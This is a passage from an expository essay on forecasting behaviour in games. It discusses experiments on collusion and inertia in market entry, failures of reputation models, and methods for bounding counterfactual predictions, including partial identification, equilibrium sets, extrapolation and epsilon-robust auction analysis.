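| 0.40 → 0.25 | 37.8 | 40.8 | 18.1 | 6.5 |
| 0.40 → 0.05 | 68.5 | 64.9 | 11.6 | 4.7 |
| 0.25 → 0.40 | 82.3 | 84.3 | 24.0 | 9.3 |
| 0.25 → 0.05 | 65.1 | 50.9 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.05 → 0.40 | 949.1 | 716.2 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.05 → 0.25 | 621.8 | 326.4 | 6.5 | 6.1 |

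In the first four rows, the full forecasts are almost as bad in the controls, and twice they are slightly worse. The errors in the last two rows are enormous because the estimator overstated the size of the smallest market. Multiplying that estimate by five or eight produced a market so profitable that no firm would ever leave it.

Comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of collusion, which adds at most 14.7 percentage points to the prediction error. Salz and Vespa also simulated the worst case, in which nobody colludes in the first game and everybody does in the second. The errors they attribute to collusion were between 0 and 33 per cent of the error in that worst case.

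Collusion had little effect because it seldom lasted. In the two versions of the game where collusion could be an equilibrium, roughly half the subjects tried it in the first period, but only slightly more than a quarter had a partner who tried it too. Successful collusion made up about 12 per cent of all quantity choices. When it broke down, firms mostly went back to the high quantity, as the Markov equilibrium predicts.

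Most of the error came from what Salz and Vespa call inertia, a tendency to stay in or out of the market more often than the equilibrium predicts. In the control for the smallest market, a firm alone in the market stayed 71 per cent of the time, compared with a predicted 46 per cent. In the control for the largest, a firm entered an empty market 44 per cent of the time, compared with a predicted 68 per cent. Practice made little difference. Salz and Vespa got better estimates, and in many cases much better forecasts, by adding a cost of switching that players feel now but don't expect to feel later.

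These results are more encouraging than the earlier theory. When Szydłowski allowed airlines to play any repeated-game equilibrium, he could not determine even the sign of the competitive effect. If firms seldom sustain collusion, a researcher who rules it out may lose little accuracy and gain a usable forecast. However, the subjects could not talk to each other, and Salz and Vespa note that successful cartels usually communicate. A forecast can also be off by 80 per cent for reasons unrelated to collusion.

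The observer in the prisoner's dilemma has even less reason to be reassured. Collusion was harmless in this experiment because it was rare and brief, but her opponent has cooperated for fifty rounds.

### When players respond in the wrong direction

Salz and Vespa's equilibrium model at least predicted the direction of change. They made 60 comparisons of entry and exit rates across states and versions of the game. Every difference had the predicted sign, and 50 of the differences were statistically significant. The collusive equilibrium predicts many of the same signs, so these results don't show which equilibrium the subjects were playing.

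When Ochs and Neral changed the borrowers' payoffs in the lending game, subjects responded in the opposite direction to the one the reputation model predicted. The model had described play well in the original game, but a guess that nothing would change would have been more accurate for the new one.

The models in the two experiments may produce their predictions in different ways. In the entry game, a larger market makes staying in more attractive to the firm itself, so a subject can respond to the change without any theory of the other player. In the reputation model, a change in the borrower's payoffs changes what the lender should do, through a chain of reasoning that few subjects are likely to follow.

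Ochs and Neral's 1992 experiment is limited evidence on its own, and the FLoRA Replication Atlas, a database of replication attempts, lists none for it. But Cox and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Jung, Kagel and Levin of a related game, in which a chain store fights off entrants. Subjects in that study also departed from the theory in ways that assumptions about their prior beliefs could not explain.

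Replacing partners also affects play, although in the standard reputation model it makes no difference whether a player builds its reputation with one long-term partner or a series of short-term ones. *Information Value and Externalities in Reputation Building* reports experiments in which long-term partners challenged the reputation-builder significantly more often than short-term partners did. Reputation-builders were more predictable than they would be in equilibrium, so testing one revealed something useful. A long-term partner can use that information later, but when a short-term partner takes the risk of testing, only its successors benefit.

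### Ranges instead of single predictions

A researcher who can't tell which model is true can report the range of predictions that the remaining models make. In the example of the firm with the unknown scrap value, suppose she knows only that the value lies between 0 and 5. She then predicts that between 64 and 84 per cent of outside firms will enter under the half-price entry subsidy. If she learns that the scrap value is at most 1, the range narrows to between 64 and 69 per cent. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, gives a general method for calculating such intervals in dynamic models and allowing for sampling error.

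Prediction is also harder in games because a game can have several equilibria even when the payoffs are known. In *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, Kline and Tamer (2024) start from all the payoffs consistent with the data and, for each, work out every equilibrium of the new game, including those in which players randomise.

An announced last round illustrates their method. Suppose two players both get *w* extra points when they both cooperate, and each knows this about the other. If *w* is below 1, they can only defect. If *w* is above 1, each wants to match the other, so they might both cooperate or both defect, and there is also an equilibrium in which they randomise. If the researcher knows that between 20 and 40 per cent of pairs have a *w* above 1, she can predict only that between 0 and 40 per cent of pairs will both cooperate. Better data on *w* could lower the upper bound,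 but the lower bound would stay at zero unless she also learned how players choose between equilibria.

Kline and Tamer prove that their set contains exactly the predictions that the model and unlimited data allow. They applied their method to airlines' decisions about which routes to serve, and the whole calculation took less than an hour on an ordinary computer. The method can handle changes to the payoffs, the number of players and the assumption about how players reason. But its starting set comes from an earlier analysis, and if that analysis left out committed players, the final range of predictions will leave out what committed players would do.

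Canen and Song (2026), in *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models*, ask when a researcher can skip the payoffs altogether and simply extrapolate from past behaviour. If airlines have already faced both restricted and unrestricted routes, she could predict the effect of lifting a restriction from how they behaved on similar routes without one. Canen and Song show that this gives the same answer as a full equilibrium analysis under three conditions:

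- The policy changes only a part of the payoffs that everybody can see.
- The new conditions already occur somewhere in the data.
- Where the policy leaves the set of possible equilibria unchanged, players go on choosing between them as before.

If some of the new conditions lie outside the data, the researcher can still calculate bounds on the forecast. Suppose a policy affects 100 routes, of which 90 will resemble routes already in the data, where an airline enters half the time. The airline should enter about 45 of those 90. It could enter anywhere from none to all of the other ten, so the forecast is between about 45 and 55 routes.

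Canen and Song tested their approach on the Wright Amendment, the Dallas law that Szydłowski also studied. They used data from before the restrictions ended in 2014 to predict entry afterwards, then compared the forecasts with what happened. The forecasts did well for Southwest and United. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to old data, although it comes from a single policy change.

The observer can't use this method on her own record, because it contains no announced last rounds. She would need records of other players who had faced one, such as those from the experiments on last-round cooperation. The formal results also cover one-shot games observed in many separate markets, and they exclude policies that change the players or their available strategies.

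### Allowing for small mistakes

A range can also allow for players who don't quite optimise. Peysakhovich, Kroer and Lerer (2019), in *Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction*, consider every combination of preferences and behaviour in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by acting differently, in either the old game or the new one. They then report the best and worst outcomes on whatever measure the analyst cares about.

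They tried this on simulated auctions with two bidders, whose values for the item were spread evenly between 0 and 1. They used data from first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, to estimate how much revenue other formats would raise. Even with an ε of 0.01, which allowed for mistakes worth about 4 per cent of the winner's typical gain, the range of possible revenue was wide.

A small mistake lowers a player's own payoff much less than it changes the total outcome. A bidder who shades its bid by Δ too much loses Δ²/2, so allowing each bidder a loss of up to ε = 0.01 permits a Δ of √0.02, or about 0.14. If every bidder shades by that amount, revenue falls by 0.14 from an expected level of about 0.33. Misreading the original bids leads to a similar fall, because bidders who had bid too high would appear to value the item more than they do. Inertia in the entry game may work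 in the same way. A firm loses little if its threshold for leaving is slightly off, but many such firms together produce far less turnover than predicted.

The range of predictions is also wider where the original data has gaps. In another test, the data came from auctions with a minimum price of 0.5, so the bids gave no information about valuations below that price. Predictions were very uncertain for lower minimum prices and much less so for higher ones.

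Computing the exact range is feasible only for small problems, so Peysakhovich and colleagues use an approximate procedure. It can settle on a local extreme instead of the true one, so the reported range may be too narrow. They also assume that mistakes reduce a player's payoff only slightly, though they acknowledge that people sometimes systematically make mistakes that lose them more.

### Limits for a single agent

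Much of this uncertainty would remain even if the agent had no opponents. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives bounds on what an agent's past behaviour can reveal about its choices in a new environment. One of its proofs constructs a model of the agent's beliefs that fits all the observations. Wherever the observations don't determine an outcome, one action fails in this model and the other succeeds.

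For example, suppose an agent took action 1 in 60 of 100 cases and succeeded in 50 of them. It took action 0 in the other 40 and succeeded in 10. It may have chosen between them using information that the analyst couldn't see. In a new environment it loses that information and has to pick one action for all 100 cases. Action 1 would succeed in 50 to 90 cases, because its results in the 40 cases where the agent took action 0 are unknown. Action 0 would succeed in 10 to 70.

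Action 1 seems better on the record, but its advantage could be anything from −20 to +80 cases. Even an analyst who knows that the agent wants to succeed and has accurate beliefs can't be sure which action it will pick. The observer's record has the same gap, since it doesn't show what her opponent expected to follow a defection.

### Acting on a range

An observer who can predict only a range of probabilities also needs a rule for choosing what to do. Take her choice between a sure 3 points and defecting in the announced last round, which gives her 6 if her opponent cooperates and 1 if he defects. Suppose she can say only that the chance of cooperation is between 0 and 1. If she wants the best guaranteed payoff, she should take the 3 points. If she wants to minimise her largest possible regret, she should play, because she could miss out on at most 2 points by playing but as many as 3 by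 sitting out.

A narrower range could remove the conflict. If evidence from similar players put the whole range below the 0.4 she needs, she should sit out, even if she doesn't know which of the three players in the opening table is her opponent.
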